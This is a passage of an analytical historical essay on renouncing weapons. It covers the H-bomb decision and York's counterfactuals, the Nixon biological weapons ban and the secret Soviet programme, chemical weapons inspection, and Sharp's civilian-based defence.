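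The three men met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, described the meeting in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. Truman reportedly asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he replied that in that case there was no choice. The majority of the committee had already accepted that the Russians might build the bomb, but had claimed that the United States could still deter them. That claim does not seem to have come up at the meeting.

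Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, announced only that the commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort to build it.

### How the race turned out

A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 0.015 megatons. The US stockpile figures below are totals that the government later declassified, and the Soviet figures are outside researchers' usual estimates.

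| Test | Date | Yield in megatons | US bombs that year | Soviet bombs that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike (US) | 1 November 1952 | 10 | 841 | 50 |
| King (US) | November 1952 | 0.5 | 841 | 50 |
| First Soviet test with fusion | 12 August 1953 | 0.4 | 1,169 | 120 |
| Bravo (US) | 1 March 1954 | 15 | 1,703 | 150 |
| First Soviet Super | November 1955 | 1.6 | 2,422 | 200 |

Wellerstein (2012), in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, puts the American stockpile in 1955 higher, at 3,057 bombs. The United States had twelve to fifteen times as many bombs as the Soviet Union by either count, and also had long-range bombers and bases near Soviet territory.

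Mike proved that the principle worked, but the device weighed more than 50 tons and used liquid deuterium as fuel. Bravo used a solid fuel, and engineers could easily adapt its design for delivery by aircraft. It was also much more powerful than its designers expected, and became one of the worst radiological accidents in American nuclear testing.

The Soviet bomb of August 1953 got part of its energy from fusion and could be dropped from existing bombers, but its design could not be enlarged to a megaton. It was slightly less powerful than King, a pure fission bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had originally proposed as a substitute for the Super.

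### York's two alternative histories

York knew the subject firsthand as the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore. In his 1975 article and his 1976 book, *The Advisors*, he asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the United States would have improved its fission bombs, as the committee wanted, and that the Soviet Union would have ignored the American example and kept working on a hydrogen bomb.

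In both of York's alternative histories, the Soviet test of August 1953 ends the American restraint. American scientists would have known at once that the explosion was partly thermonuclear, and York was sure the government would have started a very large programme in response. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, the United States would have tested something like Mike in April 1956. York thought it might well have been quicker, because scientists would have had better computers, several more years of theory, and data from a boosted bomb. He put the earliest likely date at September 1955.

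The two histories differ only in when the Soviet Union tests its first Super. York thought the test would most probably have been delayed until 1957 or 1958. Mike had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and its fallout might have contained clues about how that design worked. Without Mike, they would have had neither the demonstration nor the possible clues. In the worst plausible case, they would have needed no such help and would have tested their bomb in November 1955, as they actually did.

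| | First US Super | First Soviet Super | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years ahead |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | roughly 1 to 3 years ahead |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | between 2 months ahead and 5 months behind |

The worst case seems a little too optimistic. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, doubted that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam would have found the crucial design idea as soon without Truman's programme. They found it in March 1951, about fourteen months after Truman's announcement, while working on a test that was a response to the Soviet atomic bomb. A programme that began in 1953 might have needed longer.

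York also compared a test like Mike, which was far too heavy to be a practical weapon, with a Soviet bomb that an aircraft could carry. The Americans took sixteen months to get from Mike to Bravo. Adding those months, and an extra year for the idea, gives the United States a practical Super in August 1958, nearly three years after the Soviet Union. This is probably too pessimistic, since designers already knew about the solid fuel and might have used it from the start.

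Even a three-year lag would have been dangerous only if the Soviet Union could have used its lead to attack without suffering terrible retaliation. By the area formula, its 1.6-megaton bomb would have devastated about 2.2 times as much ground as King. This was a real advantage, but it would not have made the American arsenal harmless. To attack safely, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy the American bombers before they took off or shoot them down on the way. A Super would not have helped shoot down bombers, and an ordinary atomic bomb could already wreck an airfield. The number of bombs and aircraft would have mattered much more, and the United States was far ahead in both.

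York concluded that the fission stockpile, with the King bomb for the few targets that needed it, would have kept the United States secure even if the Soviets had got the hydrogen bomb first. Wellerstein agreed, and doubted that the Americans would ever have lost confidence in their atomic bombs as a deterrent. This kind of deterrence closely resembles cross-domain deterrence, except that both weapons are nuclear and the weaker one deters the stronger.

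The majority had written that a Super should never be produced, but in York's hypothetical histories the United States gives up waiting after three and a half years. Oppenheimer was unclear about whether the opposition was permanent when lawyers questioned him at his security hearing in 1954. In the testimony printed in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, he denied that it had been "unqualified and permanent", but conceded that the annex opposed the programme itself and not only a crash effort. If the United States had never built the bomb, its fission weapons would have had to deter a growing Soviet force of Supers for decades. They might have done so, but we can't tell from the dates York used.

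### Would Stalin have held back?

The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked on both Soviet bombs, thought that American restraint would have achieved nothing. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen a decision to stop as either a trick or a sign of weakness and stupidity, and that in either case they would have continued their own work and exploited the mistake as soon as they could.

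Historians using Soviet records and interviews after the Cold War have mostly strengthened this view. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes serious Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman made his decision, and Sakharov had the basic idea for the 1953 device in 1948. So Truman did not provoke the Soviet programme, and there is no good evidence that he could have stopped it by setting an example. Bundy, who had some sympathy for Oppenheimer and Conant, noted that they never gave solid reasons for hoping the Soviets would hold back too.

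This evidence counts heavily against the majority's hopes and supports Drexler's claim that a repressive rival will carry on. It weakens York's conclusion much less, because he assumed from the start that the Soviets would cheat. Soviet leaders could have exploited American restraint by building the Super first, but they would still have faced well over a thousand atomic bombs.

It is less clear how much the Soviets learned from Mike. Wellerstein reports that two American writers suspected its fallout had helped the Soviets, who later claimed to have bungled the analysis. Sakharov dated the decisive Soviet idea to 1954, after Mike. This fits York's view that the American test spurred the Soviets on, but does not prove it. If the test made no difference, York's worst case was more likely than he thought.

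Bundy accepted York's technical argument but objected on political grounds. He thought that no president could have avoided severe damage if the United States had renounced the bomb and the Soviets had then appeared to make a breakthrough. He thought Truman was right to go ahead, given the choice put to him. The political damage would have been real even if the military balance had not suffered. Dean's worry about the allies is similar, because people who believe a weapon is decisive may act on that belief even when it is false.

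Bundy thought the real mistake was that nobody had offered Truman an option between renouncing the bomb and building it as fast as possible. The United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests, which was essentially what Fermi and Rabi had suggested. Each side could have monitored the ban from outside the other's territory, using the methods that had detected the Soviet atomic test in 1949. Theoretical work could have continued. But there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their idea, and they didn't lobby for it.

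Stalin might well have refused such a ban, or agreed and then broken it. Either would have delayed the United States by some months. It would also have answered Strauss's worry, because an American programme that followed a Soviet refusal or test would have looked much less like a sudden hostile act. However, the ban Bundy described would probably have stopped the boosted-bomb test that the committee wanted in 1951.

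### Why the United States could afford to wait

A defender of Drexler could fairly reply that this was a very easy case, because the United States would have given up one kind of nuclear weapon while keeping hundreds, and soon thousands, of another. A country without a nuclear arsenal can therefore take little comfort from York's argument. But a defender who makes this reply also concedes that a country can give up a weapon without giving up deterrence.

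The large arsenal would have protected the United States while it waited. The country could also have kept track of the Soviet programme, because a Super needed a test that other countries could detect. Research was harder to detect. In a letter now among the State Department papers on the hydrogen bomb, written before the first Soviet thermonuclear test, the acting secretary of defense said the government had to assume Soviet scientists might have got as far as the Americans.

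The August 1953 test also gave early warning, coming 27 months before the first Soviet Super. This was partly luck, because if the Soviets had skipped the intermediate design, the first clear warning would have been the finished weapon. An American programme that began then, in November 1955, and took as long as the real one would have produced its first test in mid-1958.

York also noted that countries typically need several years to get from a working prototype to a large number of weapons. He thought that production capacity, in which the United States was ahead, would have mattered far more than a few months' difference in the first test. With one of Gubrud's self-copying factories, getting from prototype to arsenal might have taken days instead of years.

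In the meantime, the United States could have used King as a substitute. This half-megaton bomb was an extension of fission technology, which the committee did not want to give up, so the country could have had it before the Soviets tested anything as large. The committee also wanted to continue work on boosted bombs, so American scientists would have kept learning about fusion during the pause. A ban on all fusion research would have been much riskier, because the United States would then have had to start almost from the beginning in 1953.

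## Biological and chemical weapons: one ban without inspection and one with it

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile. Truman had refused to take a similar step with the hydrogen bomb, so York could only guess how the Soviets would have responded. In the case of biological weapons, we know that the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history.

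That is close to what Drexler would have predicted. It is much less clear that the United States became worse at deterring an attack. Chemical weapons are a useful comparison, because the United States kept a large stock of them for decades and then gave them up under a treaty that provides for inspections.

### Nixon's reasons

The American biological weapons programme was working well when Nixon ended it. The army had filled bomblets and spray tanks with two lethal bacteria, anthrax and tularaemia, and with several agents that would only make people ill for a while.

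In October 1969 the staff of the US National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, reviewed biological weapons and found little use for them. Their effects were hard to predict or confine. Retaliating with them would take too long, because the victims would first have to realise that an outbreak was an attack and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant. The staff doubted that biological weapons had any value as a deterrent. Every agency, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that the country should keep only defensive research.

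The staff put the case for relying on nuclear weapons most directly when they discussed chemical weapons, listing the argument that a nuclear threat might be more credible if the United States had no chemical weapons to fall back on. Nixon seems to have thought the same about biological weapons. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anybody attacked it with germs.

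Germ weapons were also cheap, and the staff thought virtually any industrial country could make them. A rich country with a nuclear arsenal has little to gain from making such weapons respectable. A draft policy from the Johnson years, which the State Department later published, already aimed to reduce the risk that American programmes would encourage other countries to start their own.

Nixon also wanted to quieten criticism of American chemical and biological warfare, which the Vietnam War had made much louder. In *Biological warfare* (2000), a review of Ed Regis's history of the American programme, the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker argued that Nixon's public reasons were false. Nixon had called germ weapons unpredictable and warned of global epidemics, but none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. In Pacific trials in 1964, a cloud of bacteria 32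 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. Tucker thought Nixon may have been trying to persuade poorer countries that an effective weapon was not worth having.

If Tucker is right, the United States gave up a weapon that worked, which makes this a fairer test of Drexler's argument than giving up one that didn't. But even a weapon that can kill a city's population can add little to the deterrent of a country that has hydrogen bombs. Better field trials would not have solved the problem of delay either.

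Nixon's order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), banned biological weapons but still allowed defensive research, including whatever offensive research the United States needed to design defences. American scientists therefore kept most of the knowledge they would need to protect people from these weapons. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) would keep monitoring other countries' programmes. The United States would also keep chemical weapons, to deter chemical attacks and retaliate if deterrence failed.

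*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes how the CIA disobeyed Nixon's order by keeping a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, until a Senate committee exposed it in 1975. The collection was tiny compared with the Soviet program, but it gave the Soviets some grounds for suspicion.

### A treaty without inspectors

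Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons that would also have banned research for weapons purposes and provided for inspection. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring these weapons. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

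From the American point of view, this was a tolerable risk. If germ weapons added nothing to a nuclear arsenal, a country that cheated would gain no important advantage. The United States had also already given up its own germ weapons, so it would not have to give up any more under the treaty, even if the Soviets ignored it.

The Soviet Union had been developing germ weapons since 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the programme had stagnated by the late 1960s. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons were far superior, and one of the programme's scientists claimed that the military command had considered closing it. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had allowed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko to suppress modern genetics.

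The programme recovered largely because of Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov. Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted the country to catch up in molecular biology. According to colleagues, he said that the Central Committee of the Communist Party would never pay for ten new drugs but would pay for one weapon. Smirnov, his ally, had run the germ weapons programme since the 1950s and believed in it. At the end of 1971 the Central Committee approved an enormous expansion.

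Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a military organisation disguised as civilian. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) dates its creation and funding to 1973 and 1974. Together with the ministries of defence, health and agriculture, it ran 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight factories could begin making germs by the thousand tons within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them. The older programme had already made weapons from anthrax, plague, tularaemia and smallpox, and the new one used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or resistant to antibiotics. In 1990, however, the stockpile still held only conventional strains.

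The size of that stockpile is uncertain. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, gave the most alarming account in *Biohazard*, where he wrote of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. He was well placed to know about Biopreparat, but its managers did not have full access to military plans.

Western governments suspected the Soviet programme long before they had proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The United States and Britain privately demanded an end to the programme in March 1990 and raised the issue as many as fifteen more times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly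 denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons program existed and promised to shut it down, but he left the same officers in charge. That September, Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military biological sites. Russian negotiators then obstructed the arrangement until the talks ended in 1996, and the three main military laboratories stayed closed to outside visitors.

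### Did the ban cause the expansion?

In *Wait a Nano-Second…*, Reynolds and Kopel (2000) argued against relinquishment. They claimed that both superpowers had given germ weapons a low priority before the ban. In their view, the Soviets greatly increased their efforts once a treaty bound the Americans, who were likely to obey it, because the Soviets could then hope for a decisive advantage. On this account, the ban created the danger it was supposed to remove.

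The dates are awkward for them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1967 | A secret Soviet decree orders preparations to match a supposed American programme |
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons |
| 1970 or early 1971 | Ovchinnikov reportedly urges the leadership to use modern biology for weapons |
| March 1971 | The Soviet Union drops its opposition to a separate biological treaty |
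| End of 1971 | The Central Committee approves the expansion |
| April 1972 | Governments sign the convention |
| 1973–1974 | The Politburo sets up and funds Biopreparat |
| March 1975 | The convention comes into force |

The Soviet leadership decided to expand its germ weapons programme before anyone signed the treaty, and the pressure for a bigger programme was older still. Even so, Soviet leaders could have expanded it because they foresaw that they would soon be the only superpower with germ weapons. Nixon had renounced such weapons in 1969, and negotiators had finished the treaty text by the end of 1971.

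Reynolds and Kopel's explanation requires Soviet leaders to have believed that the United States had really stopped making germ weapons, but historians' evidence about Soviet motives suggests that they did not. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed for their 2012 history had all attended security briefings at which officials told them that the United States was still making these weapons and the Soviet Union had to keep up. Davis also reports that Moscow did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to disarm. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services probably did know that the Americans had stopped, but he suspects that they passed on exaggerated threats to help the generals get money.

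Zilinskas even suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened the Soviet officers who wanted to close the programme, because the Americans had concluded that germ weapons were of little military use. If so, the renunciation helped the case for closure a little, but Ovchinnikov and Smirnov prevailed.

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviets false information about chemical and biological research, and after November 1969 a double agent told them that the United States had a secret germ weapons programme. The deception stopped in 1971, when the White House found out. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the deception might have led to the huge expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). Leitenberg later thought that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.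 The Central Committee papers he had seen never mention the deception, but they date only from 1986 onwards.

The Soviet records of the original decision are still secret, and none of the scientists interviewed had clearance to know why the leadership made it, so Reynolds and Kopel could be partly right. But the expansion would most likely have happened anyway. If the American programme had still been running, Ovchinnikov would have had a better argument and would not have needed to invent one.

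The lack of inspection also hurt the United States, which was honest about giving up its weapons. Writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Simon Cleobury (2024) noted that a unilateral moratorium binds only the country that declares it and usually has no means of verification. The United States let journalists watch it destroy its germ weapons. In August 1972 it also showed its former laboratories to a Soviet delegation, whose leader complained that the visit was superficial. A few tours could not rule out that the work had moved elsewhere. Regular inspections might not have persuaded the Soviet generals, but they would have made it harder to keep claiming that the Americans had a hidden programme.

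Tucker also thought Regis was too harsh in calling Nixon's decision a grand failure. He thought many more countries would probably have sought germ weapons if the United States had kept its own. That is plausible, but nobody can know how many programmes the decision prevented. Reynolds and Kopel could reply that several smaller countries worked on germ weapons even after signing the treaty.

### A weapon that Moscow could not mention

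To deter a rival with a weapon, a government has to let the rival know it exists. Soviet leaders could not do this without admitting that they had broken the treaty. Zilinskas notes that they kept the germ programme more secret than their nuclear weapons, and that few officers knew about it, even on the General Staff. Moscow is not known to have used the programme to win any concession. When the West found out about it, the programme embarrassed Gorbachev at a time when he badly needed Western goodwill.

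The Soviet biological weapons program could still have mattered in a war. The Soviet military planned to spread germs from medium bombers, by spraying them or dropping bomblets. Leitenberg found that neither method could reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and he found no evidence for reports of germ warheads on intercontinental missiles. The likely targets were therefore in Europe and China.

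Zilinskas and Leitenberg asked the scientists how the military would have used the weapons, and they gave informed guesses. In a full nuclear war, plague or smallpox might have killed survivors. That would hardly have made starting such a war more attractive, since American missiles would already have destroyed the Soviet Union.

The more worrying possibility is a limited war in Europe. Soviet forces might have used germs to sicken the defenders of ports and airfields, leaving the buildings intact for their own troops. They could have chosen targets away from cities to reduce the risk of nuclear retaliation, and an American president might well have hesitated to start a nuclear war over a sick garrison. The nuclear deterrent was weakest in this situation, and the Soviet programme might have given Moscow a real advantage.

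American germ weapons probably would not have removed that advantage. They would still have acted slowly, and the fighting for an airfield might have ended before the Soviet troops fell ill. Vaccines, masks and quick diagnosis would have been more useful. Zilinskas thought NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for such an attack. So the main harm from not knowing about the Soviet programme was probably that Western governments did too little to protect their soldiers and civilians, although Nixon's ban allowed them to do more.

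Nobody used these weapons on a large scale in the Cold War, but that does not prove that nuclear weapons deterred their use. Tucker attributed much of this restraint to moral revulsion, and Reynolds and Kopel accepted Regis's view that politics and culture mattered more than technology. Soviet planners may also have preferred weapons whose effects they could see.

### Chemical weapons and deterrence in kind

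Chemical weapons work within minutes or hours, so an army can retaliate with them during the same battle. It also has a reason to answer gas with gas, because soldiers who expect gas must wear masks and heavy protective clothing, which slows and tires them. If only one side has gas, only the other side's soldiers have to fight this way all the time. The National Security Council staff gave this as the basic military case for keeping lethal chemicals.

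The Second World War is the usual evidence that the threat of retaliation in kind deters chemical attacks. Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union all had poison gas, and none of them used it against the others on the battlefield. Churchill and Roosevelt publicly threatened to retaliate with gas. Germany also had thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but German experts wrongly thought that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. This mistake helped restrain Hitler, as did the real danger that Allied bombers would drop mustard gas on German cities. The German army also depended on horses, which are difficult to protect from gas.

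Countries that could not retaliate fared worse. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Japan used gas in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. These cases support part of Drexler's argument, since a country that can't retaliate against a weapon may well be attacked with it. But the victims also had no other way to threaten the attacker with unbearable harm, so we can't conclude from these cases that a country needs gas to deter a gas attack.

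The 1991 Gulf War comes closer to testing that. Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but did not use them against the American-led coalition. President George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam Hussein of the most severe consequences, although by his own and his advisers' later accounts he had privately decided not to retaliate with chemical or nuclear weapons. The threat may still have deterred Iraq, but it is hard to be sure because the war was short and coalition bombing had disrupted the Iraqi army.

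American officials continued to rely on this kind of cross-domain deterrence. The Nautilus Institute's *NPR Working Group #5* describes planning papers from the Clinton administration's review of nuclear policy. Participants broadly agreed that nuclear weapons should help deter countries acquiring weapons of mass destruction, but they disagreed about whether chemical weapons belonged in the same category as biological weapons.

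### Eighteen years without new production

The United States made no new chemical weapons from 1969 to 1987. The pause began partly as a wait for better weapons, not only as unilateral restraint. In 1969 the Pentagon recommended no production until binary weapons were ready. These shells contain two less dangerous chemicals that mix in flight to form a nerve agent. The country also kept about 30,000 tons of older agents, including some 13,000 tons of mustard gas that the Pentagon wanted to destroy.

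The staff admitted this was an uncomfortable compromise. Stocks in West Germany would last about five days in a large war, and they expected supplies from America to take around two weeks if there was no warning. They thought the United States was doing enough to attract criticism but too little for an effective capability. Diplomacy was another option. The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* includes a proposal for a possible chemical weapons agreement that Nixon could raise with Brezhnev on his 1973 visit. Nothing came of it for years, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspection.

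By the early 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to resume producing chemical weapons. Supporters argued that the Soviet arsenal was larger and more modern, that old American shells were deteriorating, and that Moscow would not negotiate seriously while it had such a lead. Opponents replied that the existing stock was ample and that European allies would not accept new weapons on their territory. Congress refused several times to fund production, and in 1983 Vice President Bush had to break a tie in the Senate. Congress approved the money with conditions in 1985, and production began in December 1987.

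Some of the alarm rested on Soviet deception, which Zilinskas describes as persuading senior Americans that the Soviets were far ahead. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, expected the Soviets to use chemical weapons even if NATO did not. General Andrian Danilevich, a leading Soviet planner, later claimed that the weapons had been secondary and only for retaliation, but he had an obvious interest in saying so, and the Soviet Union did have a huge stock. Still, there was no chemical attack on NATO during the halt. The old American stockpile and nuclear weapons may both have helped to prevent one, so the halt is not evidence that the United States could have done without both.

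The Soviet position changed soon after Congress voted, as supporters of production could point out. In April 1987 Gorbachev said his country had stopped making chemical weapons, and in August it accepted compulsory inspections at short notice. But he was also accepting intrusive inspection of nuclear missiles at the time, so new American shells were at most one of several reasons for the change.

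### How chemical inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

- *Declarations.* Within 30 days of joining, a country must list its chemical weapons, the places where it stores them and the factories that made them. It must also report civilian plants that handle certain chemicals, which the treaty sorts into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them.
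- *Routine inspections.* Inspectors check the declared stocks, watch as the country destroys them, and visit civilian plants.
- *Challenge inspections.* Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused country can't refuse, although it can protect unrelated secrets. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

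Routine inspection has been very successful at getting rid of chemical weapons that countries admit to having. Eight countries declared 72,304 metric tons. Russia had about 40,000 tons and finished destroying them in September 2017. The United States had about 28,000 and finished in July 2023. Both were years late, but each could verify that the other was also destroying its declared stock, so neither had to rely on the other's word.

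Challenge inspections are meant to find hidden weapons, but no member requested one in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear revealing their intelligence sources, or accusing another member and finding nothing. The treaty's strongest provision has therefore done little to deter cheating.

### Cheating despite the inspectors

Syria joined the convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy, but it did not declare everything. Its government began dropping chlorine on towns in 2014 and used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. American missile strikes that month did not end the attacks, and chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma a year later.

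The OPCW concluded in 2014 that chlorine was being used repeatedly as a weapon in Syria, and its investigators later attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force. In 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights. Inspection exposed the cheating fairly quickly but could not stop it. Chlorine also has so many ordinary uses that no treaty could remove a country's access to it.

The Novichok poisonings show another weakness of inspection, which is that inspectors who count tons in warehouses are unlikely to find a few grams in a secret laboratory. Soviet chemists developed these nerve agents in the last decades of the Cold War. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, Russian agents used one to try to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling the discarded poison. In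 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived another Novichok poisoning. British nuclear weapons did not deter the Salisbury attack either, since nobody would start a nuclear war over an attempted murder. Britain and its allies responded by expelling more than 150 Russian diplomats.

The United States determined in May 2024 that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in Ukraine. Dutch and German intelligence services reported in 2025 that its use had become widespread. Russia denies this. The OPCW found the tear gas CS in samples from Ukrainian trenches, but it had no mandate on those visits to say who was responsible. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, because it can drive soldiers out of cover and into gunfire. Ukraine has no chemical or nuclear weapons with which to threaten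 retaliation. Its experience is evidence that a country without such weapons is more exposed, though gas has been a minor weapon in a war that Russia fights mainly with artillery, drones and missiles.

### The two treaties today

The biological convention still had no inspectors in 2026. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add them, until the Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. According to Wampler, the administration objected that the protocol could not reliably detect cheating and might expose defensive research and commercial secrets. A new working group began discussing verification in 2023 but had not agreed on a scheme by the end of 2025. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban using AI.

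Germ weapons are harder to detect than chemical ones. A laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample, and a vaccine plant may use the same equipment as a weapons plant. But the Soviet programme had dozens of sites and factories able to make germs by the ton. Even without proving a violation, inspectors might have noticed that something was badly wrong at several of them, or been refused entry, which would also have been a warning. Gubrud's point about nanotechnology, that mass production is harder to hide than research, applies to germ weapons too.

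The State Department's 2025 compliance report judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological programmes and accused Russia of breaking the chemical treaty. Outsiders cannot easily check the biological finding because Russia's military laboratories remain closed. In 2022, Russia accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The Security Council declined to set up an investigation, and the biological convention had no inspectors to check the accusation.

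The two treaties differ most in how long cheating went unnoticed. Nearly eighteen years passed between the Soviet decision of 1971 and Pasechnik's defection. In Syria, the OPCW confirmed the use of chlorine within a year of the country joining, although it took longer to identify who was responsible. Conditional restraint depends on early warning of cheating. Such warning mattered less to the United States in the 1970s because the government had already decided not to retaliate with biological weapons. The American nuclear arsenal made a massive attack very dangerous for the Soviet Union whether or not anyone knew about Biopreparat. Neither the arsenal nor inspectors offered much protection against a small or deniable attack, and a stockpile of anthrax would not have helped.

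## Defence without nuclear weapons: Czechoslovakia and Ukraine

The United States gave up biological and chemical weapons while keeping thousands of nuclear weapons. Drexler thought a country might sensibly give up its nuclear weapons too, if its people were ready to resist an occupation. He wrote only a few lines about this policy, but others had worked on it for decades, and several invasions have tested parts of it.

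The idea of defending a country by civil resistance predates nuclear weapons. In 1915 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the British, after a generation of training, could defeat a German occupation by refusing to cooperate with it (Randle 1994, *Civil Resistance*). In 1938 the military commentator Stephen King-Hall urged Denmark to consider nonviolent resistance because it was so vulnerable to a German attack. Germany invaded two years later, and many Danes resisted, some with strikes and some with sabotage. Randle judges that civil resistance in occupied Europe helped to thwart the Nazis' political plans but was not aimed at driving them out, which people left to the Allied armies. After the war, none of the occupied countries seriously considered replacing its army with civil resistance.

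### Sharp's plan for an ungovernable country

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a detailed policy. In *Making Europe Unconquerable* (1985), he argued that rulers have no power of their own and need other people to accept their authority, run the railways, collect the taxes and keep the files. Even punishment requires willing police and soldiers, and it works only if the victims give in. If enough people stop cooperating, and keep refusing when the regime punishes them, it gradually loses power.

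Sharp called his policy civilian-based defence, meaning that a nation would prepare to defeat an occupier by refusing to cooperate. The government would train the whole population. Civil servants, broadcasters and railway workers would know in advance what to refuse. They would also try to win over the occupier's soldiers. Sharp wanted most of these preparations to be public, because a potential invader would have to know about them to be deterred.

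This is a form of deterrence by denial. For an invader that wants to rule, the chance of success, p, has two parts:

p = (chance of occupying the country) × (chance of governing it afterwards)

Sharp's policy reduces an invader's chance of governing a country it has occupied, whereas an army reduces its chance of occupying the country at all. To use invented figures again, if an invader has a 90% chance of occupying a country and then a 20% chance of governing it, p is 18%. If conquest is worth 100, the expected gain is 18, compared with 90 if occupation guaranteed control. The invader may still attack unless it expects to lose more than 18 through sanctions, unrest at home and the expense of the occupation.

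The calculation also shows a weakness in the policy, which assumes that the invader wants something only a cooperative population can supply. An invader that wants a harbour or a strip of land, or wants the inhabitants gone, doesn't need them to obey. Drexler worried that AI would put every invader in this position.

Sharp advocated "transarmament", a gradual change from military to civilian means of defence. A country would study the policy, add it to its existing defences and expand it over some years. It would give up its military forces only when it was confident that it could deter and defeat attacks without them, and it might decide to keep both kinds of defence. Sharp warned that a hasty change could end in disaster.

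He also admitted that civilian-based defence was "not directly a deterrent against nuclear attack". He expected it to make such an attack less likely, because a country without nuclear weapons gives no enemy a reason to strike first to destroy them. A nuclear bomb would also ruin whatever the invader wanted and might kill its own troops. In Europe, the wind would often carry fallout east towards the Soviet Union.

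These are better arguments against bombing an occupied country than against threatening one from outside. Sharp generally advised governments under nuclear threat to refuse the demands, since giving in would invite more. A government that followed this advice would risk losing a city and have no means of retaliating. Japan surrendered in August 1945 within days of losing two cities, though years of war and the Soviet attack on its forces also contributed. Drexler's word "directly" allowed for this kind of nuclear coercion.

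George Kennan, the diplomat who shaped the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, thought Sharp had made a reasonably good case. In a review for The New York Review of Books that became the book's foreword, he argued that the prospect of internal resistance had helped keep invaders out of Switzerland, Finland and Yugoslavia. But all three countries had armies, and Finland had recently fought the Soviet Union twice, so they are better evidence for combining military defence with civilian resistance than for relying on resistance alone.

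### The British proposals

Most plans for non-nuclear defence in the 1980s combined conventional forces with civil resistance. The Alternative Defence Commission (1983), an independent British group, wanted Britain to reject nuclear weapons. Its book *Defence Without the Bomb* proposed relying mainly on conventional forces and included a chapter on how civil resistance might work if an enemy occupied Britain.

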